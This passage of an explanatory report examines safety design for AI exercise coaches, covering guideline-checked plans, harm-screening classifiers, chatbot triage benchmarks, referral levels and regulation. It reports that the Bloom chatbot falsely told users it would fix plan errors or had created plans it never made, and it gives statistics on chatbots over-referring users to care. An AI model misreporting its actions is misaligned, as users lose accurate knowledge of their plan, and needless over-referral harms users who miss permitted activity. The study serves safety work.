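FITTER is a much more elaborate example. It writes 12-week exercise plans for people with cancer or stroke, which clinicians are meant to review before use. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription*, describe how it works:

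1. Fixed screens check the person's conditions, vital signs, symptoms, risk of falling and medicines for safety concerns.
2. A language model reads the whole profile, along with the concerns already found, and looks for others. It can add a concern, but it cannot remove one or weaken the limit that follows from it.
3. A fixed table turns each concern into limits, such as a ceiling on effort, a banned activity, a maximum number of minutes or a symptom that must end the session.
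4. The language model writes the plan in five steps, from the type of exercise to how it progresses.
5. Ordinary code checks the finished plan against every limit, corrects violations and checks again.

Suppose the screens rule out vigorous exercise, which caps effort at 6 out of 10, and another limit caps each session at 20 minutes, but the model writes a plan with three 30-minute sessions a week at an effort of 7. The code lowers the effort to 6 and the duration to 20 minutes. It then changes the weekly total from 90 minutes to 60 and corrects the later weeks of the plan.

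Under the one-way rule in the second step, the plan has to respect every concern flagged by either the fixed screens or the model. The model can add concerns but can't remove any that the screens flagged, so its review can only reduce the number of missed dangers and only increase the number of false alarms. Suppose the fixed screens catch 80% of real dangers and the model catches 70% of the rest. Together they catch 94%. If the screens wrongly flag 5% of safe cases and the model wrongly flags 10% of the remainder, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

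An AI coach needs a safe way to clear a false alarm. A user might write, "Passed out on the sofa after my run." A fixed screen for fainting would block her next session, although she probably means that she fell asleep. The model shouldn't be able to dismiss the concern based on its own interpretation, but it can ask her a fixed question: "Did you faint, or did you fall asleep?" If she taps "fell asleep", the code lifts the block.

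### How well FITTER's checks worked

Li and colleagues used FITTER to write plans from the records of 400 people. A different language model classified 98.5% of the plans as free of safety violations, compared with 75.8% to 85.8% for five other ways of using the same underlying model. They then removed one part of FITTER at a time and repeated the test on the records of the 300 people with cancer.

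| Version of FITTER | Plans judged safe |
|---|---|
| Complete | 99.0% |
| Without passages retrieved from guidelines | 82.0% |
| Without the language model's safety review | 76.3% |
| Without the final check and repair | 62.0% |

The final check, which contains no language model, made the largest difference. But the result is partly circular because the judging model scored each plan against the same list of limits that the final check enforces. The test therefore mainly shows that code can enforce its own list. The other five systems worked from the same profiles, but the paper doesn't describe giving them that list.

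Clinicians were less satisfied with FITTER's plans, rating 51 of the 80 they reviewed safe, 27 partly safe and 2 unsafe. Li and colleagues explain that the clinicians considered factors missing from the checklist, including severe reported pain. The profiles included each person's average pain over the past week, but the software apparently had no rule for limiting the plan when that score was high.

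FITTER also writes its plan from existing records, and nobody has tested it on a person who reports pain partway through the plan. Its plans do include a rule that cuts the total load by 20% to 30% for a week if symptoms worsen. A coach would need to find out that symptoms had worsened to apply the rule, and a cut of that size would be wrong for a possible bone stress injury.

The weakest point in a conversational coach is probably the step where the language model turns the user's message into a record. If the model's summary omits that the user blacked out, even a well-designed rule for stopping the session after fainting will not run. The fixed screening rules should therefore check the user's own words and tapped answers as well as what the model extracted from them.

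### Bloom's filter for draft replies

Stop rules control the plan, but a coach can also do harm through what it tells the user. The Stanford group behind GPTCoach dealt with this in a later iPhone app, which Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, describe in detail. Its chatbot, Beebo, runs on GPT-4o. Before a reply reaches the user, five classifiers check the draft for five kinds of harm:

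- **Bodily harm or overexertion:** the user may be in pain or at risk of injury, and the coach fails to respond to the risk.
- **Body image and eating disorders:** the coach reinforces disordered eating, unhealthy weight loss or a negative view of the body.
- **Mental health:** the coach mishandles signs of other psychological problems.
- **Negative mindsets:** the coach endorses guilt or low self-worth as a reason to exercise.
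- **Inaccurate or out-of-scope advice:** the coach gets something wrong, leaves a misunderstanding uncorrected or goes beyond its competence.

Each classifier is a language model prompt with 20 labelled examples. It returns yes or no and a reason. If any of the five returns yes, another prompt rewrites the draft using the conversation so far and the classifiers' reasons. The user sees only the new version.

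Suppose the woman with the sore shin asks about today's run and the draft reply is, "A little soreness is normal, so take it slow and have fun!" The bodily harm classifier should flag the draft because it treats a possible injury as normal soreness. The rewritten reply might tell her to skip the run and have the leg examined.

The group developed the categories from exercise guidelines, earlier research and interviews with four people: a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology, a project manager who had tested mental health chatbots for dangerous replies, a former health coach, and a lab manager who had trained health coaches. None is described as a doctor or physiotherapist. The definition of bodily harm addresses too little caution but not too much. It requires the coach to recognise a risk and, where appropriate, recommend stopping and seeing a professional. A reply that prescribes two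 weeks of rest for ordinary soreness would not break that rule, although the category for inaccurate advice might cover it.

### What the test of the filter measured

Jörke and colleagues tested the classifiers on pairs of user messages and coach replies, half of them harmful. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful replies that the classifier flags.

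| Examples | Bodily harm: precision | Bodily harm: recall | Any category: precision | Any category: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 used to tune the prompts | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 100 test examples, original labels | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 100 test examples, corrected labels | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The first row overstates the filter's performance, because the group had adjusted the prompts to do well on those examples. The test examples came from ten outside researchers and give a fairer measure, but there were only 20 per category. Only ten of the bodily harm examples were harmful replies, so each miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. A classifier that catches nine of the ten could have a true recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

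The group later decided that seven of the 100 test examples were labeled safe but should have been labeled harmful. Correcting such a label tends to improve the results because it turns a false alarm into a correct flag. But the other categories account for all seven corrections, so the small gain for bodily harm seems to come from variation between runs of the classifier.

The test of the rewrites is weaker. Jörke and colleagues ran every harmful reply through the rewriting prompt, then used the same classifiers to judge the results. The classifiers still flagged 1.15% of the rewrites from the tuning examples and 0.18% of those from the corrected test set, but none for bodily harm. However, a classifier that misses a certain kind of bad advice will also miss it in a rewrite. The test would have been more convincing if a physiotherapist had reviewed the originals and rewrites without knowing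 which were which. The group describes the results as evidence that rewriting reduces risk, not that it eliminates it.

### Most flags would be false alarms

The published figures for bodily harm from the original test, 0.92 precision and 0.88 recall, also imply that the classifier wrongly flags about 8% of safe replies when half the examples are harmful. This false alarm rate equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision, or 0.88 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92.

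In real use, far fewer than half of a coach's replies should be harmful. If 1 in 100 is harmful, then out of 1,000 replies the classifier catches about 9 of the 10 harmful ones and also flags about 76 of the 990 safe ones. About nine in ten flags are then false, even though 92% of its flags in the test were correct. If 1 reply in 10 were harmful, 44% of the same classifier's flags would be false.

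Bloom runs all five classifiers on every reply, which increases the number of false alarms. The original figures imply that 27% of safe replies were flagged in at least one category, and the corrected figures imply about 15%. Both rates probably overestimate false alarms in ordinary conversation, because the test included difficult borderline cases and most real replies are more like "Nice work on today's walk." Jörke and colleagues accepted extra false alarms to catch nearly all harmful messages.

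That was reasonable, because a needless rewrite usually means only a slightly longer wait and a blander answer, while a needless stop makes the user miss a training session. If every flag in the example cancelled a workout, 76 people would miss one needlessly for every 9 harmful replies caught.

The two harms can overlap, though. If a rewrite adds "stop exercising and see a doctor" to a good answer about sore thighs, a user who follows that advice stops exercising needlessly. One participant in Bloom's field study complained that whenever she mentioned not feeling good, the answer was "go see the doctor". Someone who gets this answer every time may ignore it when they do need a doctor.

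A flag on the draft is also weak evidence of the user's condition. It means the coach was about to give poor advice, which can happen even when the user has only delayed soreness. The coach should therefore rewrite any flagged draft, but stop the session only if what the user has reported warrants it.

### What has to change after a stop

Once the coach has told a user to stop, several other parts of the software have to change.

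| Part of the software | What should change | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | Remove or replace every session that loads the sore part, including any already sent to her watch | Tomorrow's intervals stay on the calendar |
| Progression | Suspend increases and lower the starting point for her return | The plan resumes at a level she has not trained for |
| Reminders | Cancel those for blocked sessions | A notification urges her to run |
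| Streaks and rewards | Count advised rest or a replacement session as completed | She loses a reward for following the advice |
| Memory | Record the body part, side, start date, answers and block | The next conversation starts from nothing |
| Follow-up | Set a date to ask about the pain again | Nobody finds out whether it got worse |
| Conditions for resuming | Record what has to happen before the block ends | Running returns on a date, whatever the shin feels like |

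Bloom sends the user a reminder each morning about the day's activities and another message in the evening. It also sends a message 15 minutes after each planned session, which, if she has not done the session, asks her to mark it complete or reschedule it. A flower on her phone's lock screen grows as she completes the week's plan. If she doesn't finish the plan, the flower starts over the following week.

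Suppose a user's plan has four 30-minute runs, and a flower in the app blooms when she completes the plan. Her shin starts to hurt after the second run. If she rests but the plan stays the same, she stays at 50% and the flower never blooms. If the coach replaces the last two runs with cycling that doesn't hurt, she can still reach 100%. Deleting those two runs would also work, because the two she did would then make up the whole plan. Rewards like this aren't a problem as long as they are based on the revised plan.

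Bloom's memory is a dated summary that a language model writes after each conversation and the software adds to later ones. This works well for preferences, such as morning walks, but is risky for injuries because the summary may leave one out or reduce "pain on the bone, worse each run" to "some shin soreness". A fixed injury record that the model can read but not delete is safer. It should keep past injuries after the pain has gone, so that the coach can take an earlier stress fracture into account.

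The conditions for resuming should depend on why the coach stopped the exercise. For delayed soreness, the coach only needs to set a date a few days ahead and ask about the soreness that day. For a diagnosed tendon problem, it can use the pain scores and the morning check. For a suspected bone stress injury or a faint, the block should stay until a clinician has cleared the user, even if the user reports nothing further. The coach should keep asking how the user is during the block, since someone who hears nothing from a training app for six weeks may not come back to it.

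Most of the apps let users choose how quickly they return to training. Carslaw explains in *Logging an injury* that URUNN reduces an injured runner's volume and builds it back over the following weeks, with a choice of a gentler or a standard return. Offering that choice is reasonable for a minor strain. But a keen runner is likely to choose the faster option, and the software should not offer it to someone whose pain began on a bone.

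### When the chat and the plan disagree

On Tuesday evening, a woman tells her AI coach that her shin hurts. The coach asks good questions and tells her not to run until someone has examined the leg. She agrees. At seven on Wednesday morning, her phone shows "Intervals today: 6 × 400 m. You've got this!" The advice in the chat was right, but the software didn't update the training plan, which generated the reminder. She may reasonably conclude that the coach has reconsidered.

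A coach can easily tell a user that it has changed the plan when it hasn't, because a language model's reply and a change to the plan are separate actions. To edit a plan in Bloom, Beebo has to call a function that adds or deletes a workout. Jörke and colleagues report that it sometimes called these functions with wrong details, which led to errors in the plan. It then told users that it would "fix the issue later", which it could not do. In early versions, it also told people that it would create a plan and then didn't call the function to do so. The filter doesn't catch these false claims, because a sentence like "I've taken tomorrow's run off your plan" is safe whether or not it is true.

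The group solved one of these problems by having the software block the conversation during planning until it confirms that the model has called the plan function. They also let Beebo make only small edits to the plan outside the scheduled check-ins, because in early tests its attempts to replace the entire plan could destroy much of it.

When a stop rule applies, the coach's code could first change the plan and cancel the reminders, then read the plan back to confirm the change. The language model would write its reply only after that check, based on what the plan now contains. If the change failed, the reply should be, "I couldn't remove tomorrow's run. Please don't do it."

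The software should also recheck for active blocks before sending each session or reminder. This would catch workouts that another part of the program added after the conversation, such as a missed run that an algorithm rescheduled overnight. Developers can test the whole process by reporting a sore shin on Tuesday and checking what arrives on the phone on Wednesday, since the chat alone wouldn't show whether the software still sent an interval workout.

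## Referring the user to a professional or emergency care

Blocking runs protects the leg of the woman with the sore shin for now, but nobody has examined it. The coach still has to tell her whom to see and how soon. If it only says "consult your doctor", she has to work out whether that means tonight or next month.

### Four levels of referral

An AI coach needs at least four levels of referral, because "see someone" covers everything from an ambulance to a routine appointment.

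| Level | Typical reports | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Chest pressure that doesn't go away; collapse or confusion in the heat | Stop and call an ambulance |
| Same-day assessment | A faint during exercise, even if she feels fine now; severe muscle pain with dark urine; an ankle that can't take four steps | Do no exercise and see a clinician today |
| Appointment within days | Pain on a bone that starts earlier with each run | Stop what loads the painful part and book an appointment |
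| Self-care with a review date | Delayed soreness; a mild strain | Train around it and answer the coach's question on a set day |

Some problems fall between the top two levels. For example, someone with back pain and new numbness between the legs should go to an emergency department at once but may not need an ambulance.

*Integration of sports and exercise medicine into Saudi primary care*, a review for family doctors, gives two time frames that fit this scheme: same-day assessment for a concussion, and early referral to a sports physiotherapist for an injury that hasn't settled within two to four weeks. Self-care therefore needs a review date, so that the two weeks don't pass unnoticed.

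### What a usable referral contains

A referral should give the reason, the time frame, what to do in the meantime and what would make the problem more urgent. For the woman with the sore shin, it could read:

"Please have a physiotherapist or doctor examine your shin this week, and don't run until then. The pain is on the bone and starts earlier each time you run. You can cycle or swim if that doesn't hurt. If walking becomes painful, get it seen the same day."

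She can repeat the reason to the receptionist when she books. She is also more likely to go because she can see that the advice follows from her own answers. The last sentence matters because her leg may get worse before the appointment.

Chatbots often include all of this information but leave the user unsure what to do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives an example from ChatGPT-5.5. A user wrote only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply advised them to sit down and sip water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, and asked its questions only at the end. Hua and colleagues argue that the right reply was a few questions with a brief precaution. A coach should likewise ask first, then choose one level of care and state it in the first sentence of its recommendation.

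### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began a three-day test of how well it judged urgency, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They used 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 responses in total. According to the paper's supplement, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini with reasoning.

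The chatbot had to choose one of four levels. Half the responses concerned cases with a single correct answer:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

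News reports focused on the bottom row, which is based on only two scenarios. Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 were a worsening asthma attack and five were diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 other responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

A few of the scenarios resemble what users might tell an AI coach. ChatGPT Health never advised waiting more than 48 hours to seek care for new chest pain on exertion. For low back pain with signs of a possible infection or tumour, its advice was not urgent enough in one of 32 responses. It did worse with a harmless case of blood in the urine after exercise, where its advice was too urgent in 19 of 32 responses. However, a coach would first have to consider muscle breakdown in such a case.

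Two other findings probably carry over to exercise pain. Patients who could safely stay at home got advice that was too urgent 95% of the time when the message contained no measurements, compared with 34% when it did. Users with sore legs rarely have measurements such as blood test results to share. In the asthma case, the chatbot identified a warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A coach could make the same mistake with acute compartment syndrome or muscle breakdown, where the user may seem well enough at first and the danger shows in how the symptoms change.

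OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". She had a point, because the prompt required the chatbot to answer with a single letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

### The retest on newer models

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 case descriptions, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompt, the models chose too low a level of urgency in 17% of responses to the emergency cases. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same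 rewritten messages with a single letter.

The 50% is less alarming than it looks. Every one of those misses was counted as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the answers typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe, and disagreed with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

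The 52% figure from the original study is a poor estimate of how often current chatbots miss emergencies. But the retest doesn't show that ChatGPT Health reliably catches them, because a product can behave differently from its underlying model. In the retest, about 60% of the free-form answers gave conditional advice, which works if the user can and does check the condition. A coach can avoid relying on this by asking the user directly, "Do you have numbness between your legs?", and then recommending a single level of care based on the answer.

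### When members of the public use the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used messages written by ordinary people, rather than by doctors as in the ChatGPT Health test. The Oxford-led team randomly assigned 1,298 adults in Britain to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance.

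When given the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using those models chose the right level less than 45% of the time, which was no better than the control group, and they named a relevant condition less often than the control group did. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

Much of the loss happened in the conversations between users and the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

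The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Newer ones would surely score higher on the scenarios alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. Even a better model can't take a runner's fainting into account if she mentions only her knee. This is a strong reason to have the coach ask about warning signs itself and to test it on real people. The team also tried simulated patients, but they were poor predictors of the results with real users.

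### Most current models refer too readily

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 case descriptions that real people had posted online, giving each model every case ten times. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer releases. Across all the models, about 90% of answers were wrong when self-care was the right advice. GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 217 of 450 answers wrong, and 216 of those recommended more urgent care than necessary. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the results show little about how often the models miss them.

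CARE-Bench covers models from several companies and includes a fourth option, asking for more information. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 messages, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. The table shows the error rates of four of the models when given that instruction.

| Model | Missed a need for professional care | Recommended professional care needlessly or too early | Missed a need for urgent care |
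|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 56.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 48.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7% | 14.6% | 37.3% |

Gemini Pro rarely referred people to a professional needlessly, but it missed most of those who needed one. The other three models erred toward over-referral to varying degrees, so a developer who picks a model because it misses few emergencies may also get more unnecessary referrals.

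The models over-refer partly because they answer too soon. When the right reply was a question, the 11 models asked one only about a third of the time and most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. The results are limited because GPT-5.5 both helped write the cases and classified the answers. The "urgent" category also combines same-day care with emergencies, so the test can't show whether models distinguish the two.

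In contrast, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 were too cautious in only 5% to 7% of responses. They recommended too low a level of care in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases, respectively. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, which is more relevant to exercise pain, found that both models had limited sensitivity for serious causes of low back pain. Neither result supports letting a language model choose the level of care by itself.

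### Letting a fixed rule choose the level

Telephone triage nurses use guidelines that list questions in order of urgency, and the first question answered yes determines the triage level. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks the guideline and answers its questions from a nurse's notes, and ordinary code then finds the first yes. On 566 invented cases, this system chose the right level 95% of the time, compared with 47% when the same model, GPT-5.2, chose the level directly. The share of cases assigned too high a level fell from 44% to 2%.

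The comparison is biased in favor of ALLMTS because the publisher of the guidelines also wrote the cases, each to test one guideline question. Still, the approach fits an AI coach well because the developer can see which answer led to each referral, and the coach can give the user that answer as the reason.

ALLMTS treats anything the notes don't mention as a no, which would be dangerous to copy. That assumption is reasonable for notes in which a nurse has recorded the relevant findings, but not for a runner's two-line message about her knee.

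### What needless referrals cost

The best-known evidence of over-referral in exercise advice comes from Zaleski, Berkowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot*. In March 2023, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for exercise recommendations for 26 groups, such as healthy adults and people with arthritis. They compared the answers with guidelines from the American College of Sports Medicine. Of 161 pieces of content, 15 were inaccurate, and 8 of those (53%) concerned medical clearance before exercise.

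The 53% is a share of the errors. Of the 24 answers that discussed screening, a third got it wrong. At least one of those judgements seems harsh, because the answer for cancer survivors recommended working with a healthcare provider "or a qualified exercise professional", which doesn't require a doctor's permission. The test also used questions about how to exercise, not reports of pain.

The college's guidelines let inactive but otherwise healthy people without symptoms start light or moderate exercise without medical clearance. The guidelines base referral on how active someone already is, how hard they want to exercise, and whether they have symptoms or heart, metabolic or kidney disease. The college doesn't want screening to put people off exercise, since most have more to gain from starting than from a check-up. Unnecessary clearance can also worry people and take up appointments that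 others need. Even so, by an estimate that Zaleski and colleagues cite, the guidelines would send about 54% of people to a clinician before any exercise.

*The AI recommendation paradox* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts exercise advice as unsafe if it leaves out necessary screening. But a coach can screen a user without requiring medical clearance, by asking about her symptoms, illnesses and activity and referring her only if the answers call for it.

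A user in pain has a symptom, so the case for referring her is stronger. But a needless visit still has drawbacks, and the coach has to weigh them against the risk of waiting.

### When a visit is worth it

The earlier calculation about rest can be adapted to referral. The coach should refer when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a serious injury, *H* is the harm that delay would add if the injury is serious, and *C* is the cost of a visit that turns out to be unnecessary. The figures below are assumptions, chosen only to show how the rule works.

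Suppose a late diagnosis of a bone stress injury would add 60 days without running, so *H* is 60. An unneeded appointment means a fee, half a day off work and some worry. The user considers this as bad as losing three days of running, so *C* is 3. Referral is then worthwhile when *p* is above 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

If the woman with the sore shin has a 30% chance of a bone stress injury, the expected harm of delay is 18 days, well above the 3 days that would justify a referral. If the man with sore thighs has a 0.5% chance of anything serious, the expected harm is 0.3 days, so the coach should ask him again on Thursday instead of referring him. An examination can also miss the injury. If it catches only three in four, a visit prevents an average of 45 days of harm per injury instead of 60, and the probability needed to justify a referral rises from 5% to about 7%.

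If a coach refers users who have at least a 5% chance of needing a visit, 19 out of 20 users right at that threshold will not have needed one. A developer who sees many unneeded visits should not conclude that the rule is wrong.

The same reasoning helps set the time frame. Once the woman has stopped running, waiting three more days adds little harm, so an appointment this week is soon enough. If she kept running, each day of delay would do more harm. Compartment syndrome can destroy muscle within hours whatever the user does, so it can't wait for an appointment. This reasoning, like the calculation about rest, doesn't apply to a possible heart attack.

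### Users who cannot afford or reach care

Some users will reply that they have no insurance, no car or no time off work. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, mentioning such obstacles did not significantly change the level of care ChatGPT Health recommended, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a meaningful effect. The level should stay the same, because these obstacles don't make an injury less serious, but the coach should adapt its advice on how to get that care.

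The coach can ask the user, "Can you see someone this week?" If the answer is no, the coach can suggest a nurse helpline, a community clinic with reduced fees, a video appointment or a physiotherapist who sees people without a doctor's referral. In an emergency, it should tell users in the United States that hospital emergency departments generally have to examine and stabilise them even if they can't pay, though the hospital may still bill them.

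If she can't see any health professional, a permanent block on running would probably lead her to run without the app. For pain in a lower-risk part of the shin, a cautious fallback is for her to go four weeks without pain, the longest pain-free period that George and colleagues found, before she begins the same gradual return to running. She should stop again if any pain comes back. No trial has tested this as a substitute for an examination. The fallback would be unsafe for pain in the groin or the front of the shin, or if she has fainted.

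### Handing over to a person

Some services employ human coaches or physiotherapists, which makes referral easier because the user doesn't have to find one. A human coach can change the user's training and may notice on video that she is limping. A physiotherapist can assess the injury and decide whether she needs a scan. Zaleski and colleagues consider exercise professionals well equipped to screen people before they start to exercise, so the AI coach doesn't have to send a user who only needs screening to a doctor.

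When the software refers a user to a professional, it should pass on her own description of the problem, her answers to its questions, her recent training and any block on her training plan, so that she doesn't have to repeat herself. It should also tell her when to expect a reply and keep the block in place until the professional lifts it. Otherwise, if she hears nothing over a weekend, she may assume that she can run.

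Emergencies should never go into the queue for a human coach. If a user reports chest pain, replying that "one of our coaches will be in touch" is dangerous, even if someone follows up within the hour.

### How the law shapes the wording

Companies have a legal reason to prefer vague referrals. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law excludes software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a nonbinding guidance that replaced a 2019 version in January, sets out the agency's policy on low-risk wellness products.

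According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, even lower-risk software can attract FDA oversight if its claims or functions suggest clinical decisions or time-critical use. This is awkward for careful developers because advice to call an ambulance is highly time-critical, but it would be perverse to leave that advice out for legal reasons.

Whether software counts as a medical device under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's intended purpose, as shown in the labelling, instructions and advertising. Software intended for lifestyle and well-being doesn't count. But the definition expressly includes software for diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating an injury, which is close to what an AI coach does when a user is hurt. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally needs an independent body's assessment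 before it can be sold.

Small differences in wording and function can matter under either system. The right-hand column is a plain reading of the rules, but a regulator would look at the whole product.

| What the coach tells the user | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| "Today's run is off. Try an easy ride if it doesn't hurt." | Exercise advice |
| "The pain is on the bone and getting worse, so have it examined this week." | Referral based on symptoms |
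| "You probably have a stress fracture." | Diagnosis |
| "Do these calf raises daily to heal your Achilles tendinopathy." | Treatment |

The second reply gives a reason and a time frame without naming a condition, which shows that a coach can be specific without diagnosing. The pain-monitoring model is a harder case. An app that only schedules calf raises prescribed by a physiotherapist and records pain scores is little more than a diary. But if the app chooses the exercises and adjusts the weight to treat a diagnosed tendon problem, its maker would struggle to claim that the app is unrelated to treatment.

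A disclaimer can inform users of a product's limits and provide some evidence of what its maker intends, but it can't make up for a feature that contradicts it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", but Ramaswamy and colleagues also quote the company's description of a tool that recommends how urgently to follow up with a clinician. They argue that such products work as triage tools regardless of the disclaimer, because people use them that way.

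National Law Review advises makers of wellness products to review their marketing, in-app text and notifications together. An app would probably fail that review if its terms of use rule out medical advice but its notifications promise to "fix your shin pain".

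## Encouragement that keeps people active without dismissing pain

An AI coach can give the right advice about a sore knee but word it so badly that it fails. Users may give up exercise if the reply frightens them, or stop reporting pain if the reply dismisses it. Research on pain offers some guidance on wording, though nearly all of it was done in clinics and laboratories.

### How fear can turn pain into inactivity

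The fear-avoidance model is the best-known account of how pain makes some people inactive. *Endurance and avoidance response patterns in pain patients* sets out its steps, which might go like this for a man whose knee hurts when he squats:

1. He feels pain during a squat.
2. He takes it as a sign of serious harm, such as a knee that is wearing out. Psychologists call this catastrophizing.
3. He becomes afraid of bending the knee and watches for every twinge, so he notices more of them.
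4. He stops squatting, then avoids stairs and long walks. His pain and worry ease at first, which encourages him to keep avoiding them.
5. Over the following months he loses strength and sees less of the people he trained with. Everyday activities now hurt more, and the cycle begins again.

According to the model, someone who doesn't find the pain alarming returns to his usual activities and recovers.

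Vandael, Vervliet and colleagues (2023) explain in *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior* that avoiding a movement that causes acute pain can keep an injury from getting worse. Avoidance becomes a problem when it continues after the tissue has healed, because a man who never squats can't find out that squatting is safe again. He may also begin to avoid similar movements that never hurt. A coach that takes squats out of his plan should set a date to try them again.

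*A meta-analysis of the associations of elements of the fear-avoidance model* (Rogers and Farris, 2022) pooled 335 studies of 65,340 people and found medium to large associations between fear and disability. *Kinesiophobia and Clinical Outcomes in People with Chronic Low Back Pain* found that for every 10 points higher people scored on a questionnaire about fear of movement, they rated their pain 1.2 points higher out of 10 and scored 3.2 points worse on a 24-point measure of disability. But these studies measured fear and disability at the same time. People in worse pain have more reason to be afraid, so the association could exist even if fear did no harm.

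Studies that follow people over time provide weaker support. In *Rethinking relationships between fear, avoidance and pain-related disability*, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), the physical therapist Tim Wideman notes that the few studies to test the cycle itself largely failed to confirm it. He found very little evidence that people who avoid one feared movement become inactive in general, and inconsistent evidence that people with chronic pain are less fit than others. Another IASP commentary reports that fear predicted later disability in some back pain studies but not in others, and that more robust studies found smaller effects. However, *Model of Fear of Movement/(Re)injury Runs Clockwise From Catastrophizing* (Monticone, Arippa and colleagues, 2025) reports support for the order of the steps in people with chronic back pain.

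Wideman still thinks fear and avoidance matter, but he suspects the risk factors add up instead of forming a cycle. Someone who is alarmed, afraid and depressed would then have a worse outlook than someone who is only afraid. IASP's *Fear avoidance model* adds that patients seldom look frightened. They just avoid the movement, which is understandable if they believe pain means damage.

A coach should avoid giving users new reasons for alarm and should ask what they think the pain means. The research doesn't justify warning them that a week without squats will start a spiral of disability. Most of it also concerns people with chronic pain, while many app users will have had a sore knee for only a few days.

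### When words add to the pain

Alarming words can make something hurt more. This is an example of the nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces or worsens a symptom. Varelmann, Pancaro and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Nocebo-Induced Hyperalgesia During Local Anesthetic Injection* with 140 women who were about to have an epidural or spinal anaesthetic. They randomly assigned each woman to hear one of two descriptions of the same numbing injection, given beforehand. One group heard that the injection would numb the area and that they would be comfortable. The other heard that they would feel a big bee sting and that this was the worst part. The median pain score was 3 out of 10 in the first group and 5 in the second.

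A two-point difference could matter for a coach that uses pain scores. It would move a runner with a diagnosed tendon problem from 4, which is within the pain-monitoring model's limit, to 6, which is above it. However, the women were describing a few seconds of pain that a clinician at the bedside had just predicted, whereas a sore knee can last for weeks and an AI coach's words arrive on a phone. The experiment makes it plausible that a coach's wording affects how much exercise hurts, but it can't show how large the effect would be.

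Some alarming phrases are also inaccurate. A coach that writes "your cartilage is wearing away" is guessing, because it hasn't seen the knee or a scan. "Your knee is sore when it bends under load" describes only what the user reported.

The coach should not soften an urgent warning to avoid a nocebo effect. If someone has chest pressure or new numbness between the legs, getting to hospital in time matters more than avoiding a little extra pain. The coach should be just as clear in telling the woman with the sore shin not to run, but it doesn't need to describe the bone breaking.

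### People who push through pain

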